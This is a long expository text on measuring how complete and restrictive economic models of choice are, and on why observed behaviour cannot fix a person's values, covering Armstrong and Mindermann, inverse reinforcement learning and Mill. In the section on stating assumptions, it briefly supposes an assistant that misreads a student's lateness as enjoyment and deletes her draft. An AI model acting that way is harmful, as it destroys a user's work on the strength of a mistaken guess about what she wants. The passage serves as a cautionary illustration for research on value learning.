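Adding a habit strength, a context term or more values to Ana's model would make it fit her behaviour better, even if the addition described nothing real. Economists use three measures to deal with this. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that a model captures, restrictiveness is how much conceivable behaviour it rules out, and description length combines fit and flexibility in one score.

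### Why a good fit can mislead

*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two models of how people value lotteries. Both have two adjustable parameters and predict a lottery's "certainty equivalent", the guaranteed sum that a person considers just as good as the lottery. In the first model, a version of expected utility, both parameters affect how quickly extra money loses its appeal. In the second, called dual theory, every extra dollar is worth the same, but people distort probabilities. One parameter sets the shape of the distortion and the other sets how optimistic it is overall.

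Cueva simulated 10,000 sets of noisy answers from each of two models, expected utility and dual theory, with 50 lotteries in each set, and then checked how often various methods identified the right model. Two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, score a model on how well it fits, with a penalty for each parameter. They almost always picked dual theory when it had produced the answers, but picked expected utility only 48% of the time when it had, which is no better than tossing a coin. Both models have two parameters, so the penalties cancel out and the criteria pick whichever model fits better. Dual theory is flexible enough to fit noisy answers from expected utility about as well as expected utility does.

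The usual safeguard is to test a model on data not used to fit it. In cross-validation, researchers fit the model to most of the data, predict the rest, and repeat until they have predicted every part. Cross-validation did better, but it still recovered expected utility, the true model, only 68% of the time. The two parameters of expected utility have much the same effect on its predictions, so small amounts of noise can change their estimates a lot and make the predictions unstable. A false model with steadier estimates can then predict new answers better than the true one.

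### Completeness

Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a measure of completeness in 2022. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, gives the formula:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

The baseline is a crude prediction that needs no theory. The best achievable error is the error of the best possible prediction from the same information. A model that predicts no better than the baseline has a completeness of 0, and one that reaches the best achievable error has a completeness of 1.

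Suppose 15% of workers would accept a dull job at a low wage and 62% would accept it at a high wage. The numbers come from an abstract example in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* by Einsiedler (2026). The baseline predicts the average, 38.5%, at both wages, so its squared errors add up to (0.385 − 0.15)² + (0.385 − 0.62)² = 0.110. Now take a model in which the share at the low wage is always the square of the share at the high wage. Its closest prediction is 26% and 51%, with a total squared error of 0.024. If a perfect prediction is possible, the model's completeness is (0.110 − 0.024)/(0.110 − 0), or 0.78.

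With real people, the best achievable error is rarely zero, because people answer the same question differently. If many people have answered each question, researchers can estimate this error with a "lookup table", which predicts the average answer to each question. Einsiedler did this for 179 people in Zurich who gave certainty equivalents for 25 lotteries. One lottery offered a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs and otherwise nothing. The baseline prediction was 10 francs, the midpoint between the prizes, and the lookup table's prediction was the average answer, 15.16 francs.

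Across all 25 lotteries, the average squared error was 133.69 for the midpoints, 61.70 for the lookup table and 63.70 for the later version of prospect theory, which had three fitted parameters. The theory's completeness was therefore (133.69 − 63.70)/(133.69 − 61.70), or 0.97.

Prospect theory captured nearly everything about the average answer that could be predicted from the prizes and probabilities. But its error was still 48% of the baseline's, so it did not explain 97% of what people did. It could not explain, for example, why one person would accept 12 francs for a ticket and another wanted 18. This is also why the 97% can't be compared with the 9% of variance that a basic value might explain, which is a share of all the differences between people. Liang points out that once a model is nearly complete, looking for a better formula is futile. Better predictions then require new information,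 such as who is answering or how the experimenter described the lottery.

### Restrictiveness

A completeness of 0.97 is less impressive if the model could have fitted almost any answers equally well. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) proposes testing this by generating many sets of made-up answers at random, fitting the model to each and measuring how large its errors are. This test extends an idea from revealed preference research, where economists compare people's scores on Afriat's index with those of simulated random choosers.

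The formula has changed slightly since then. The version in *Could It Have Fit Anything?* by Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) is:

restrictiveness = model's average error on made-up behaviour / baseline's average error on the same behaviour

A model that can fit everything scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1.

In the wage example, imagine that the two shares could be any pair of numbers between 0% and 100%, all equally likely. A baseline that always predicts 50% has an average squared error of 0.167. Suppose the model with the squared share also requires that no more than 70% of workers accept the high wage. Einsiedler calculates that the model's average error is 0.125, so its restrictiveness is 0.125/0.167, or 0.75. A looser model might keep the 70% limit but require only that the share does not fall as the wage rises.

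| Model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Low-wage share is the square of the high-wage share | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Share does not fall as the wage rises | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The looser model fits the real workers perfectly, but it would also have fitted many imaginary ones.

When Fudenberg and colleagues applied the test to lotteries in 2020, they found that prospect theory with three parameters was nearly complete but not very restrictive, because it could also fit most of the made-up answers quite well. A version with only the two parameters for distorting probabilities fitted real answers almost as well and ruled out considerably more of the made-up ones. By contrast, a model of how people play an unfamiliar game, which assumes that players think only a limited number of steps ahead about one another, fitted most made-up play badly and real play much better. This is good evidence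 that the model captures something specific about people.

The score depends on what researchers count as conceivable. Fudenberg and colleagues left out imaginary people who value a lottery less than a plainly worse one, because prospect theory and its rivals all exclude such people. Einsiedler includes them, so that a theory gets credit for excluding them. This exclusion alone earns little credit, scoring 0.046 on Einsiedler's scale, which differs from the original but also runs from 0 to 1.

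Completeness and restrictiveness can show that one model is better than another on both measures. But they don't determine which model is better overall in the common case where one fits better and the other rules out more.

### Description length

Cueva combines the two considerations using the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Suppose you have to send somebody a list of what people did, and you have both agreed on a model beforehand. If the model gives an outcome a probability P, the shortest code for that outcome has a length of −ln P, so good predictions make for short messages. To stop flexible models from winning automatically, the principle adds a charge:

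description length = −ln P(actual data) + ln [sum of P over all conceivable data]

Each P is the highest probability that any version of the model gives to those data. The first term measures misfit. The second penalises flexibility and grows as the model becomes able to fit more of what people might have done.

Cueva applies this to an experiment in which 96 people planned how to play a two-player form of the prisoner's dilemma. One player cooperates or defects, and the other then responds. Each person stated what they would do as the first player and how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, so there were eight possible plans. Without a model, describing one person's plan takes ln 8, or about 2.08, nats.

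Purely selfish people would never cooperate as the second player. Participants returned cooperation often enough that cooperating as the first player earns more on average, so selfishness allows exactly one plan. Cueva assigns a probability of 1 to every plan that a model allows, because some version of the model predicts it with certainty, and assigns 1/8 to every other plan. The penalty for selfishness is then ln(1 + 7/8), or 0.63. The selfish plan was chosen by 13 people. The other 83 add a misfit of 2.08 each, or 1.80 when averaged over all 96.

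| Model | Plans allowed | People it fits | Misfit | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 1 | 13 | 1.80 | 0.63 | 2.43 |
| Caring what would happen if everyone acted alike | 3 | 53 | 0.93 | 1.29 | 2.22 |
| Caring about the other player, depending on who is ahead | 4 | 54 | 0.91 | 1.50 | 2.41 |
| Anything at all | 8 | 96 | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The last row is the Texas sharpshooter's utility function. It fits everybody perfectly, but specifying it takes exactly as much length as listing people's plans without a model. The other three do even worse. They improve when Cueva adds logit noise, which makes some departures from a model less surprising than others. The best of them, the second row, then has a total of 1.86, which is 11% shorter than the plain list. A model with one moral parameter therefore explains some of these people's behaviour, but not much.

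The same method distinguishes between the two models of risk. The complexity penalty is 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for dual theory, although each has two parameters. With these penalties included, comparing description lengths identified the right model 99% of the time, whichever one had produced the answers.

The complexity penalty also depends on the questions the experimenter asks, so the choice of questions can favour one theory of what people value before anyone has answered them. If all the prizes are similar in size, how quickly extra money loses its appeal hardly affects people's choices, and a model with that as its only parameter can produce few distinct patterns. In one of Cueva's simulations, narrowing the range of prizes cut such a model's penalty from 2.50 to 0.19. With the narrower range, cross-validation recovered the model only 56% of the time when it was true, while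 description length recovered it 99% of the time.

These differences affect how many latent quantities seem necessary to describe people's choices. Cueva fitted ten models separately to each of the 179 people in Zurich, using lotteries over losses as well as gains. When the models were compared by description length, a model with a single parameter for distorting probabilities was best for 86 people, and the fullest version of prospect theory, which has four parameters, was best for only 15. When they were compared by cross-validation, the fullest version was best for 78.

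The simpler answer is not necessarily right. One of the two candidates was always true in the simulations, but all ten models of the Zurich participants may be wrong. The penalty also requires a judgement about precision, because it becomes infinite if there is no limit to how exact a model's predictions can be. Cueva therefore has to set a minimum amount of noise, which for the Zurich data was based on the size of the steps in which people could state their answers.

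### Parameters chosen before the data

Prospect theory reached a completeness of 0.97 with parameters fitted to other people's answers to the same 25 questions. Someone predicting the results of a new experiment would have to get the parameters from earlier research. To see how well that works, Einsiedler drew parameters at random from distributions based on published estimates and averaged the errors of the resulting predictions.

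| Theory | Completeness when fitted | With parameters from earlier research | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 | 66% |
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3% |

Disappointment aversion assumes that people give less weight to the better prize because they fear missing out on it. It predicted about as well as expected utility when its parameters were fitted to the data, but hardly better than guessing the midpoint when they came from earlier research, so nearly all its apparent success came from the fitting. Expected utility kept the largest share of its completeness with parameters from earlier research, but it had less to begin with, and prospect theory still predicted better.

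The method penalises a theory not only when earlier estimates are wrong but also when they vary between studies, as they do a good deal for prospect theory. The 66% therefore doesn't mean that a third of the theory's success wasn't real. The result is also slightly biased in the theory's favour, because the Zurich experiment is one of the many studies behind the published averages.

Einsiedler also drew parameters evenly from the whole range researchers consider plausible. All three theories then did worse than the midpoint, with completeness scores of −0.50 for prospect theory, −0.21 for expected utility and −0.83 for disappointment aversion. The formulas alone were therefore of little use for prediction. To forecast people's answers, we also need to know how much less they care about each extra franc and how much they overrate small chances.

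A model of the average person can also fail to describe how people differ. Einsiedler scored the theories again on how well they reproduced the whole spread of answers to each lottery. Prospect theory had a completeness of only 0.29 with one set of parameters for everybody, and 0.89 when the parameters could differ between people. The same few parameters may describe everyone in Zurich, but only if their sizes can vary from person to person.

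### Noise from hard comparisons

Some of the variation that a value model misses may come from the difficulty of the choice. In the logit model, the chance of a mistake depends only on how far apart two options are in value. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that it also depends on how much a person has to weigh up. They measure how easy a comparison is by the ratio

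r = |difference in total value| / sum of the weighted differences on each attribute,

where the differences in the sum all count as positive. At Ana's weights, the bank is better than the clinic by 2.0 on pay, while the clinic is better by 0.9 on free time and 0.8 on usefulness. The net difference is 0.3 and the sum is 3.7, so r is 0.08. Now suppose Ana compares the bank with another bank that offers the same job for slightly less pay, 8.4 points instead of 9. The net difference is again 0.3, but so is the sum, and r is 1. The logit rule with μ = 1 gives the better job a 57% chance in both cases. In the version that Shubatt and Yang use for simulations, the chance is 1 − ½√(1 − r), which is 52% against the clinic and 100% against the second bank. The second figure is much more believable than 57%, because nobody has to think hard about whether to accept less money for the same work.

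Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on choices between phone plans, between lotteries and between payments at different times. They collected more than 66,000 decisions in their own experiments and took over a million decisions about lotteries from earlier studies. Some people faced the same problem twice. For phone plans, about 5% changed their answer when r was close to 1, and more than four times as many did when r was lowest. For lotteries, the share who changed their answer rose from 16% to nearly 30%. People also took longer and felt less sure when r was low. These patterns remained when Shubatt and Yang compared only problems with similar differences in value.

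Their model captured 70% of the predictable variation in choices between phone plans, and over 90% in choices between lotteries and between delayed payments. For lotteries and delayed payments, it was also more restrictive than the leading models, so its success there is hard to attribute to flexibility.

The model can also explain some apparent changes of mind without any change in values. Most people choose a 94% chance of $4.75 over a 19% chance of $23.50, but name a higher price for the riskier bet, which seems to contradict their choice. Shubatt and Yang suggest that a long shot is hard to compare with sums of money, so people's prices for it shift towards the middle of the range on offer. If that is right, the contradiction should disappear when people value each bet in a unit that is easier to compare with the long shot. They tested this by asking people what chance of winning a larger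 prize would be as good as each bet, and on average the contradiction disappeared. They found the same with payments at different times, where nobody had tried this before.

This is some of the best evidence that a fixed scale can still fit people's choices if researchers model the noise properly. But we can learn little about values from the phone-plan result, because participants chose on behalf of an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and earned more if they saved the customer money. The experimenters had therefore decided what counted as valuable, and the 70% measures how well the model predicts people's mistakes in pursuing it. Like the logit model, it also cannot produce the circular choices that Tversky observed, and in its basic form it cannot produce the Allais choices either.

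### Flexible learners as a ceiling

A lookup table needs many answers to each question, which researchers seldom have outside the laboratory. They can instead train a flexible machine-learning system on the data and use its error to estimate the lowest error achievable, even if the system explains nothing. Liang reports that several well-known economic models predict almost as well as these systems, including models of how people value lotteries with two or three outcomes and of how often people cooperate on average in repeated prisoner's dilemma games.

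These ceilings are provisional. If a system would predict better with more data, the true ceiling is higher, and every model below it is less complete than researchers think.

In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices on about 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than earlier studies had used, and trained neural networks to predict them. Some networks had to follow the structure of expected utility or prospect theory, while others had fewer constraints. Those constraints improved predictions when data were scarce. But with enough data, the best predictions came from networks that could value a gamble differently depending on what it was paired with, which a fixed scale does not allow. The researchers then used what the networks had learned to build a more readable model that blends simpler theories in proportions that depend on the pair of gambles.

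Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in 2025, extends this approach to much of experimental psychology. They further trained a large language model on written records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants held back for testing better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure or used a kind of task that was not in the training data.

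Psychologists disagree about what this achievement means. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers replied that a system can predict people's choices without working as people do, and pointed out that Centaur can recall strings of digits far longer than any person could. The critics seem right that good predictions do not make Centaur an explanation. Nobody can read a short theory, such as a list of values, off its billions of parameters, but it can help researchers find one. The Centaur team, for example, found choices that Centaur predicted but a simple model of choosing between products did not, and used them to improve the simple model until it predicted about as well as Centaur.

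Researchers can approach the dispute more precisely by measuring restrictiveness, because they can train an AI system on made-up behaviour as easily as on real behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and You did this for lotteries with two methods, a language model that predicted the answers directly and one that worked as an agent, writing and running its own code. The two were almost equally complete on real answers, but the agent was much better at fitting made-up ones. A two-parameter version of prospect theory was considerably more restrictive than both and nearly as complete, so it ruled out much more behaviour while predicting real answers nearly as well. For these lotteries at least, the short theory therefore has a better claim to explain the answers than the flexible learners do.

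### From lotteries to the rest of life

Lotteries appear so often in this research partly because they are easy to study. The prizes and probabilities are fully stated, many people can answer the same question, and nobody's friends, habits or promises are involved. A high completeness score for lotteries means that a model captures most of what can be predicted from the prizes and probabilities. It doesn't measure how well the model predicts choices in which other things matter.

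Einsiedler deals with this by including a theory's *scope*, the set of domains it is meant to apply to, in the evaluation. Researchers assign each domain a weight based on how much they think it matters, multiply the theory's completeness in each domain by that weight, and add up the results. Domains outside the scope contribute nothing. Suppose a theory has a completeness of 0.9 for lotteries and applies to nothing else. If lotteries make up 5% of the behaviour we care about, the theory's overall score is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045.

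Widening a theory's scope improves its score only if the theory beats the baseline in the new domain, and it may not, even in a closely related one. The people in Zurich also valued 25 lotteries in which they could only lose money. When fitted to those answers, prospect theory was as good as before, with a completeness of 0.98. But with parameters from earlier research on losses, its completeness was −0.29, compared with 0.64 for gains. If gains and losses count equally, its overall score is 0.17, whereas it would have been 0.32 if the theory's scope had covered only gains. A rule with no parameters, which values every lottery at its average payout, scored 0.44 across the two domains.

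The parameters also differed between gains and losses. Prospect theory had an average completeness of 0.98 when it was fitted to each separately, but 0.83 when one set of parameters was used for both. That is still high, but the same people were answering the same kind of question in the same experiment, and only the sign of the prizes had changed. The weights that describe someone's choices of career, diet and friends could easily differ more from one another.

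Liang suggests that a model that predicts imperfectly in many domains can be more valuable than one that is highly accurate in a single domain, because what researchers learn in one setting helps in others. By that standard, Schwartz's ten values have an advantage over prospect theory, since people can apply them to almost anything, even if they predict most of it weakly. To compare the two properly, researchers would need a baseline and a best achievable error for every area of life. They can estimate both for a lottery that 179 people have valued, but would find this much harder for a choice like Ana's, which nobody else has faced in quite the same circumstances.

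## Separating values from mistakes in observed behaviour

A model that predicts a person's behaviour as well as possible might still be wrong about what the person values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of somebody who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict every cigarette and still wrongly represent the person as valuing smoking.

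*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) addresses a much more general version of the problem. It proves that an AI system cannot learn what people want from their behaviour alone.

### One behaviour, many sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R measures how good each act is by the person's own values. The planner p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour they produce together, p(R), and can't work out either part from behaviour alone. Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell what either number is, because almost any number could be one of them.

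The smoker, Carl, smokes after lunch every day, and on his way home he always waits for the traffic to pass before he crosses the road. At least four combinations of planner and reward predict this behaviour. In the first two rows of the table, every other action has a reward of 0.

| Planner | Reward | What would help Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Does whatever has the highest reward | 1 for smoking, 1 for waiting | Cigarettes |
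| Does whatever has the lowest reward | −1 for smoking, −1 for waiting | Quitting, and walking into traffic |
| Smokes and waits, whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Gives too much weight to the present | Smoking and being run over both do more harm than good | Quitting |

Most people would choose the last row. Evans and colleagues model this kind of temptation by dividing a reward that is d periods away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and each period is a week. A cigarette gives Carl 3 units of pleasure at once and 8 units of harm four weeks later. With the cigarette in front of him, the pleasure counts for 3 and the harm for 8/5, or 1.6, so he smokes. When he thinks about a cigarette ten weeks from now, the pleasure counts for 3/11, or 0.27, and the harm, now fourteen weeks away, counts for 8/15, or 0.53, so he plans to have quit by then.

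But all four rows make the same prediction about Carl's cigarettes, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that there is no limit to how many more rows we could add. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever reward function it is given. Carl's behaviour is therefore compatible with his caring only about polishing doorknobs, provided he is bad enough at pursuing it. If somebody tries to help Carl without making any assumptions about the planner, then whatever they do, there is a reward function by which the resulting loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

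Even when people are perfectly or nearly rational, their behaviour doesn't fully determine their values. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many combinations of rewards, beliefs and attitudes to the future lead to the same choices. Someone who never saves may care little about old age or expect to die young. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even when an observer knows how someone discounts the future and how their acts change their situation, behaviour determines the reward only up to a term that depends on the situation. For example, if we gave Carl 5 extra points for arriving at work and took them away when he left, with an adjustment for the delay, none of his choices would change.

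Observers can resolve some of this ambiguity by watching a rational person in many different environments, but this does not work once mistakes are possible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, the observer already knows what Carl would do in every situation he could face, so watching him in more environments would add no information.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and usually prefer the simplest. The planner that always does the worst thing looks contrived, so this preference ought to rule it out. All the rows fit equally well, but perhaps the sensible one has the shortest description.

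Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Suppose we have such a program for the sensible row. Running it produces Carl's action in each situation. Adding a few lines gives us the third row ("ignore the rewards and do that") or the first (the Texas sharpshooter's utility function), so the programs for those rows are at most a few lines longer than the sensible one, however complicated Carl is. We can also reverse all his values by putting one minus sign in front of the rewards and another inside the planner. The two signs cancel out, so the predicted behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

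So simplicity can favour the sensible row by at most a few lines. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it favours the other rows, because a sensible account has to record which of a person's acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, people offered different prices for goods depending on the last digits of their social security number. A sensible account would have to specify how strong this bias, called anchoring, is and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify what is rational where people disagree. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais choices in 1974, they disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

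This part of the case is a conjecture and is weaker than the proof. An account can contain more information than the behaviour it explains without needing a longer program. The shortest program for Carl's behaviour may well contain something like goals and temptations, but a preference for simplicity still would not identify his values, because no labels would mark which parts of the program they are. The version with two minus signs would also still be almost as short.

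Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the planner with no aims, because it runs about as fast as any program that produces Carl's behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated excludes the silly rows as they stand, but still allows a mixture in which Carl is aimless on weekdays and perfectly rational at weekends.

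### What Carl says

Carl says he wants to quit smoking, but his words alone can't show whether he values it, because speaking is also behaviour and the theorem applies to it too. If a rational planner gets a reward for smoking and another for saying "I want to quit", it will do both, and people do sometimes say such things just to please a doctor or a spouse. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, calls words interpreted in this way "speech acts" and compares them to a dishonest politician's speech. To use Carl's words as evidence of his values, we have to assume that he is sincere and knows what he values.

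Training a system to recognise lies does not avoid this assumption. *Normative assumptions*, an online essay on using people's answers to define their values, points out that somebody would have to label the lies, and those labels would also be human statements that might be biased or false.

Sammy Martin, a reader of Armstrong's essay, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Carl smokes but approves of quitting, and if the same values underlie both, the difference must come from bias. This comparison could mean fewer assumptions are needed, but it does not show whether the bias is in Carl's smoking or in his approval of quitting. He might approve only because his friends do. Martin accepted that researchers would still have to say what counts as a bias.

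Regret seems harder to dismiss, because people often express it about their own acts. A second essay, *Normative assumptions*, describes someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the phone. If we assume that expressed regret is accurate, the person prefers the sword. But they might still be thoroughly irrational, wanting both the sword and to lie about it, but lying so badly that they tell the truth. If we also prefer simple explanations, seeing them repeatedly try to get the sword would make this less plausible. Simplicity can therefore help once we have made another assumption.

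The assumption about regret is not always right. A person who has just opened a present from a formal relative will probably claim to like it, whether or not they do. One reader imagined a person who regretted every choice, so we could not infer their preferences from their regrets. The rule would need exceptions for cases like these, and we would have to decide on those exceptions.

### What a brain scan could add

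Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns behaviour, so evidence about how the behaviour comes about might be better for separating values from mistakes. They give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob is playing as if he had it. Alice calls the bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. Her choice fits both explanations, but if she were a computer program, we could check whether she calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner.

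This works only if we know what the parts of the program stand for. A programmer might have named a variable "chance of winning", but neurons have no names. A signal in Carl's brain that rises when he sees a cigarette might reflect how much he values smoking, or a craving that keeps him from acting on his values. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

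Even knowing exactly how something works may not be enough to tell us what it values. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes a machine whose entire program is to press one button until somebody flips a switch, then press another until they flip it back. The machine may value pressing the first button, in which case the switch overrides its values. It may value pressing the second, in which case the switch lets it act on them. Or the switch may change what it values. Nicotine's effect on Carl can be described in the same three ways. Brain research could rule out some of these descriptions, but only if we have already decided what distinguishes a change in somebody's values from an obstacle to acting on them.

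### Learning people's mistakes where the goal is known

If we know what somebody is trying to do, we can see how they go wrong. Economists do this when they assume that a player serving in a game wants only to win, and then work out the player's beliefs from the choices. Perhaps we could learn about Carl's impatience from how he plays chess, where he wants to win, and then correct for it when we interpret his smoking.

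Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated people who moved around a grid of good and bad squares. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations and others were overconfident or underconfident. A neural network learned how they planned from tasks with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in other tasks. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned imprecisely, and its errors reduced accuracy far more than learning people's biases improved it. An exact model of rational planning did better, even when it was slightly wrong.

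Better networks may solve that problem, but the method would still have to assume that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. We may be unable to infer from Carl's patience at chess how patient he is with a cigarette in reach. The method also requires knowing what people want in at least some tasks. Shah and colleagues tried replacing this knowledge with the assumption that people are close to rational. Without either, the method could not distinguish someone who always gets what they want from someone who always gets the opposite.

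How much we can learn about someone's values also depends on what we assume about their mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning how to get what they want. If we assume only that their average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, we can learn which act they like best in each situation, but generally not how they rank the rest. If we assume that they follow something like the logit rule, we can estimate the whole reward function, because the worse a mistake is, the less often they make it. This extra knowledge comes from the assumption, which is not very realistic. The person would have to know exactly how good each option is to make mistakes at the right rate.

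### Stating the assumptions openly

Every method needs assumptions, so researchers can state them and let others object. Evans and colleagues did this with a simulated person who heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Their model allows for temptation and false beliefs as well as random errors. In a set of three trips, the person chose donuts twice and the café once. A model that allowed only for random errors implied that the person preferred donuts, while theirs gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. That is only slightly better than even odds, but it shows that an assumption about mistakes can reverse the conclusion.

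Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain such walks, and the participants, like the model, rated temptation as the best explanation. But they had already seen the person go to the café twice, and their agreement with the model shows only that they share an assumption with it.

An explicit assumption about how people make mistakes can also be wrong. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. Most of us would say that the student misjudged how long the work would take. A model that attributes every mistake to impatience might infer instead that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

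It is also hard to explain why we count some influences on choice as mistakes. Nobody thinks it irrational to prefer cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, but almost everybody calls it a bias when a random number changes what people will pay. *Normative assumptions* suggests that judgements of rationality are largely judgements about what should not matter. If a seller insults one customer and compliments another, and the second offers more, that seems less like a mistake. If the exchange is broadcast to the world, the difference seems perfectly reasonable. One reader added that even somebody who repeatedly loses money through circular choices could be rational if they enjoyed making them. We assume they don't because people rarely care about such things, but we can't derive this from the choices. Welfare economists who try to "purify" preferences by removing mistakes need assumptions of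 the same kind.

The main disagreement is about how many assumptions we need to separate values from mistakes. In a discussion of Armstrong's essay on the button-pressing machine, a critic described picking up a knife and making a sandwich with it instead of stabbing themselves. If we assume that this was roughly what they wanted, we can reject the reversed values and a huge number of other absurd ones. Armstrong agreed, but replied that many wrong reward functions would remain, and that by the time we had added enough examples to exclude them all, we would have written the right one by hand.

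The critic is right that the absurd rows in Carl's table are not a practical problem. The harder cases are those where sensible people disagree, such as whether a smoker who enjoys every cigarette and worries about cancer is making a mistake. Armstrong thinks a few labelled examples of biases and preferences might be enough for a learning system to make sense of everything else people have written about them. But preferences and biases may be too entangled for that, and the system would then go wrong on cases the examples didn't cover. Researchers could test this by checking whether a system trained on one set of labelled biases recognises others as people do. Success would show that the system had learned how people judge mistakes, which is useful even if those judgements are open to dispute.

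There may not always be a right answer about what someone values. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is imperfect, because what Carl values may be a fact about him even if his behaviour does not reveal it. But if nothing in his brain corresponds to a separate planner and reward function, the assumptions we use to discover his values also partly define what we mean by them.

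### Values in the way people divide up possibilities

All these methods take for granted a list of situations and acts to which a person's values apply. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the way people draw up this list may be part of what they care about.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer believes meat and dairy should be kept apart. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "Should I have meat or dairy?", and she still thinks of a day as ending at sunset. These divisions affect what she does, because she might eat something different if she asked instead whether she wanted spicy food.

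Such divisions may only reflect a person's values, as they would in a robot whose designer first decided what it should achieve and then gave it the most useful map for that goal. A robot that finds its way through a hedge maze needs a map of the paths, while one that trims the hedges needs a map of their heights. Once we know the robot's goal, abilities and surroundings, we learn nothing more about its values from its map.

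Human divisions have other sources. In one study, French speakers watching a video were more likely than German speakers to say that a new event had begun when something changed direction, which matches a difference between the languages. Memory also changes slowly, and redrawing every division whenever a person's values changed would take a lot of effort. Masha's divisions therefore contain information about what she has cared about that we couldn't infer from what she now finds rewarding. Aronowitz concludes that they are part of her valuing and that she is ambivalent about her former religion.

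In another example, Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes and chooses double, which are slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that a visible coating matters much more, but he never thinks to compare windows by coating. On the usual view, Hamza fully values birds but plans badly. Aronowitz's view is that if Hamza regularly overlooks the distinctions that matter for birds, part of him does not care about birds. He could become more consistent by changing which distinctions he draws or what he says he values.

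There is fairly good evidence that the ways people divide up their options have sources other than their current rewards, but it does not establish that these divisions are values. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether the divisions still reflect values people have abandoned, and a sceptic could call Masha's question a habit, like pressing a lever for food one no longer wants. The argument is more convincing for Hamza, because caring about something seems to involve noticing what affects it. It applies only to agents with limited time and memory, such as people. An ideal agent could consider every distinction, so it would not miss one that mattered, however it divided up its options.

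Carl may divide his day into the stretches between cigarettes. If he asks himself only when to have the next one, he never considers not having it. We could explain this as bad planning by somebody who wants to quit, or we could say that part of him still cares about smoking. He would smoke the same cigarettes either way.

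## Moving from a description of values to a prescriptive framework

Even if researchers could show that part of Carl values smoking, they still would not know whether he ought to value it, or whether a friend who wants what is best for him should buy him cigarettes. Answering those questions requires a prescriptive framework, and many people have tried to build one from what humans already want.

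### Mill's argument from desire

The most famous attempt dates from 1863. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, argues that happiness is the only thing desirable for its own sake. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it, just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it.
2. Each person desires their own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person.
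3. The general happiness is therefore a good to all persons taken together.
4. People desire nothing except happiness, its parts and the means to it.
5. So only happiness is desirable as an end, and promoting it is the test of all conduct.

Mill treats step 4 as a question of fact that people can settle only by observing themselves and others. His version is broader than the hedonism that Batson tested, because he accepts that people want virtue and money for their own sake. Money was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", but people associate it with what it buys until having it becomes part of their happiness. In a similar way, Ana came to care about telling jokes. But if everything a person comes to want for its own sake counts as part of their happiness, no observation could show that they want anything other than happiness.

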